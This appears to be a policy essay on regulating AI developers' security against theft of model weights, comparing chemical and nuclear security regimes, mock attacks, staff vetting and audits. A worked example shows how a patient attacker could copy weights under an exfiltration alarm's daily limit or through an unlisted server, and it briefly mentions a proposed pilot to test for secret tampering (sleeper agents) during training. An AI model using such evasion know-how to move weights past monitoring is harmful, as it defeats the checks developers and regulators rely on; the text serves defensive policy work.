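Developers change their models and networks every week, while regulators review plans over months or years. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI governance must operate at "software speed", but DHS went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities.

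But the regulator could approve only the parts of a plan that change slowly, such as what kind of attacker it must stop, how many people can copy the weights and who can switch off an alarm. The NRC's rule for changing plans would then fit quite well. A developer could move a model to new machines and report it later, but would need permission to double the number of staff who can copy the weights.

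The rule's weak point is that the licensee first judges whether a change weakens the plan. This would matter more on a computer network, where one wrong setting can let intruders in unnoticed. Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers regularly scan their networks for known weaknesses and send the regulator the results. Scans help, but they can give false assurance. In the payment card industry, according to research that Mitch and colleagues cite, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received security certificates.

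### Attacks by outsiders

Mock attacks have the best evidence behind them of any feature of these security programs. In the 1990s, they exposed serious weaknesses at more than a third of the nuclear sites tested, all of which had NRC-approved security plans.

Mock attacks should be easier to run on a computer network than at a reactor. Testers can safely attack a network without warning its defenders, so they can see how well the defenses work under normal conditions.

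Government testers can imitate foreign intelligence services better than most private testers, because some government teams use classified information about how those services operate. Their tests may also last longer. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network while imitating a foreign government, whereas private tests typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues.

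Developers may not want government testers in their networks. They could worry about trade secrets, customer data and service disruptions, or fear that any weakness the testers find will lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the developer's security team watches the attackers work. This would build trust, but it would not show whether the team would have noticed the attack without advance warning.

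Testers are also scarce. CISA's team lost staff in early 2025, and the military's teams have long had trouble filling posts. But testing ten developers for eight months each, once every two years, would occupy only three or four teams.

The conflicts of interest in the nuclear exercises show why the mock attackers must be independent. Outside assessments of AI developers have a similar problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

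### Vetting staff

Like chemical companies, AI developers cannot search the government's files themselves, but a terrorist watchlist would be the wrong list for finding spies. Mitch and colleagues describe three kinds of help that the government could offer:

- full security clearances for staff in sensitive roles, which only US citizens could get;
- a narrower background check that could include foreign nationals, after which the developer would decide whom to employ;
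- a pass-or-fail search of security databases for names that the developer submits, similar to the CFATS program.

AI research depends heavily on people born abroad, so developers could lose some of their best researchers if clearances were required. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog, and incomplete or outdated records could flag innocent people. A foreign government could still recruit or blackmail someone who had a clean record when hired.

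Developers could reduce these costs by vetting only the people who can copy the weights or control access to them. They could also adapt the NRC's two-operator rule for alarm sensors by having software require two people to approve every copy of the weights. This control does not depend on guessing who is honest. It would also work on AI agents, which cannot be screened through criminal record checks but may have more access than many employees.

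### Enough people to judge the plans

An AI regulator is unlikely to face a backlog like the one at DHS, because security rules may cover only a few companies. The EU's rules, for example, may apply to only about 5 to 15. DHS once expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month, and at that rate a regulator could process 15 plans in about two weeks.

An AI developer's security plan would be much harder to judge than a chemical warehouse's. DHS had only two specialist cyber analysts for its whole program, and an AI regulator would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire such people.

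A regulator without enough staff may be tempted to let companies certify themselves. The US Department of Defense let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors found that some contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires outside assessments of many contractors, according to Mitch and colleagues.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals for private firms to audit developers' security under public supervision, and for a public body to evaluate the most safety-critical models. To avoid the conflict of interest that arose at nuclear plants, the regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer.

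### Laws that expire

There is a reasonable argument for putting an end date in an AI law, despite the way CFATS ended, because the law's requirements may not suit the models and networks in use five years later.

The argument against it is that a developer expecting the law to end in two years has little reason to start on protections that take a long time to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

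Congress could instead leave the basic duty in force and have the regulator revise the detailed requirements every two years. If it still wanted an end date, it could order the before-and-after measurements of security that nobody made for CFATS.

### Where weights differ from chemicals and uranium

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This could mean that developers' defenses work, that a developer did not disclose a theft, or that nobody noticed one because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

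AI rules therefore need to emphasize detection more than the chemical and nuclear rules did. Mock attackers could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real model weights, and the regulator could record whether anyone noticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that specialized hardware could hold the weights and enforce limits on their use. The hardware could also let outsiders verify a developer's commitments about who has access to a model.

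One of the best results of CFATS was that thousands of facilities cut or changed what they stored. This result does not carry over to AI developers, because a thief needs only one copy of a model, and a developer has to keep at least one even if it deletes the spares.

Chemical and nuclear security plans are secret, but AI frameworks are public, so a detailed framework could help a thief. An article in War on the Rocks argues that transparency cannot protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, and that these companies resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary businesses.

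A developer could publish which kinds of attackers it defends against and whether it passed its tests, and show the details only to inspectors who visit its offices. That would avoid creating another central store of security plans like CISA's.

### A developer that keeps every promise

Suppose an AI developer has a 2,000-gigabyte model. In its published framework, the developer says it expects the attacker to be a criminal group that gives up after 30 days inside the network. The developer promises an alarm that sounds if more than 50 gigabytes leave the network in a day. Such a group could take at most 1,500 gigabytes without setting off the alarm. That is three-quarters of the model, which the developer considers useless to a thief.

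A foreign intelligence service would not give up after 30 days. At 50 gigabytes a day, it would have the whole model after 40 days without setting off the alarm. RAND assumed that a leading state agency would have a year for such an operation.

The company also has an old test server that everyone has forgotten. It holds a copy of the weights and has its own internet connection, which has no alarm. In its framework, the company promises alarms only on connections in its inventory. This one isn't listed, so the company is still keeping its promise.

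| Check | Would it reveal the 40-day theft? | Would it reveal the forgotten server? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the framework to see whether it covers the required subjects | No | No |
| CFATS-style inspection | Probably not, because the alarm works as described | Only by luck |
| Mock attack that stops after 30 days | No | Possibly |
| Review on paper against a government-specified attacker with a year | Yes, by simple arithmetic | No |
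| Mock attack based on that stronger attacker | Yes, if the testers have enough time | Probably |

The inspection would still be useful, because an inspector who tested the alarm would find out if someone had set it to 500 gigabytes by mistake. But an inspector who objected to the 30-day assumption would have the same problem as under CFATS, because there would be no official standard for how long to assume an attacker might stay.

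Specifying a stronger attacker would reveal the 40-day theft without anyone breaking in, but finding the forgotten server would require an actual search or attack. A mock attack that was too short might still miss the slow theft. If testers spent 25 days of a 60-day exercise getting in, they would have only 35 days left for a theft that takes 40. They could avoid this by starting inside the network or by showing on a small scale that they could repeat the theft every day.

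The example resembles real frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". Because "eventually" sets no deadline, it would be hard to show that the developer had broken the promise about state-level actors. The evaluation also gave the framework 0% for quantitative security thresholds.

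### Proposals based on the older regimes

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) observes that nearly all Western AI regulation so far is management-based. Coglianese and Crum defend this approach by comparing it to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore as long as someone holds the other end. They cite chemical facility security as a precedent, but warn that companies may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. The successes they report are in pollution and food safety, not in security.

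Mitch and colleagues offer the most detailed design for AI security. In their strictest option, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and sort developers by the number of computing operations used in training:

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Write a plan to defend against foreign governments; undergo regular audits and government break-in tests |
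| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Write a plan that includes a set of baseline measures; undergo yearly audits |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Register models and certify that the baseline measures are in place |

The regulator would review and approve security plans, and developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. For the worst violations, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training until a developer fixed a critical problem.

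This design would include most of the features missing from CFATS or the state AI laws. But like the early CFATS risk score, its tiers reflect how much harm a stolen model might do, not how easy it would be to steal. Mitch and colleagues also warn that the strictest option would cost the most and could slow innovation.

The milder options are to make good security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, to let the industry run its own certification scheme, or to rely on voluntary cooperation. All three depend on developers choosing to take part, so strict requirements might deter the companies that most need them.

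*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further than periodic inspection. It proposes government-set hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on the oversight of nuclear plants and large financial institutions. An examiner on site every day could notice a forgotten server or a disabled alarm. But examiners may become too close to the people they work beside.

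Other government tests, existing or proposed, would measure different things. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well AI models can hack. Such tests can show that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but not whether someone could steal it. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (Miyazono) proposes a $250 million pilot that would include mock attacks on leading AI companies to find out whether someone could secretly tamper with a model during training.

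The United States may already have a form of prior approval for AI models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework for this system, so it was unclear even which models were covered. Secrecy about a plant's guards can make an attack harder, but secrecy about which models need approval seems unlikely to protect their weights.

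### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software rather than a physical material, changes quickly, and is built by private companies. They also object that outsiders struggle to verify what developers do and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Much of this criticism concerns treaties and proposals for an international agency, not the protection of individual sites. Private ownership doesn't prevent lawmakers from copying the NRC's approach, because the NRC also regulates private companies. The difference between physical material and digital files matters more, because guards and fences cannot stop someone from copying a file over a network. But Hatz argues that such differences can be useful to study because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

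For protecting against theft by foreign governments, the atomic bomb project is a closer precedent than today's nuclear power plants. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AGI is AI with human-level abilities) describes the strict security at Los Alamos, where the government monitored communications, separated working groups and housed the scientists' families. Soviet spies still got through. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that key ideas about advanced AI would leak even from a site guarded that closely.

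Ord's conclusion may be too pessimistic for model weights, because a scientist can memorize an idea but not terabytes of numbers. The conclusion still suggests that strict security may not stop a foreign government with people inside the organization.

Disagreement about how much harm a security failure would cause is harder to resolve. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little history of security failures at AI companies seriously harming society, whereas regulators of nuclear energy and electricity can point to such precedents. Someone who expects little harm from a stolen model could accept that government-run mock attacks would find weaknesses and still think the attacks aren't worth the cost.
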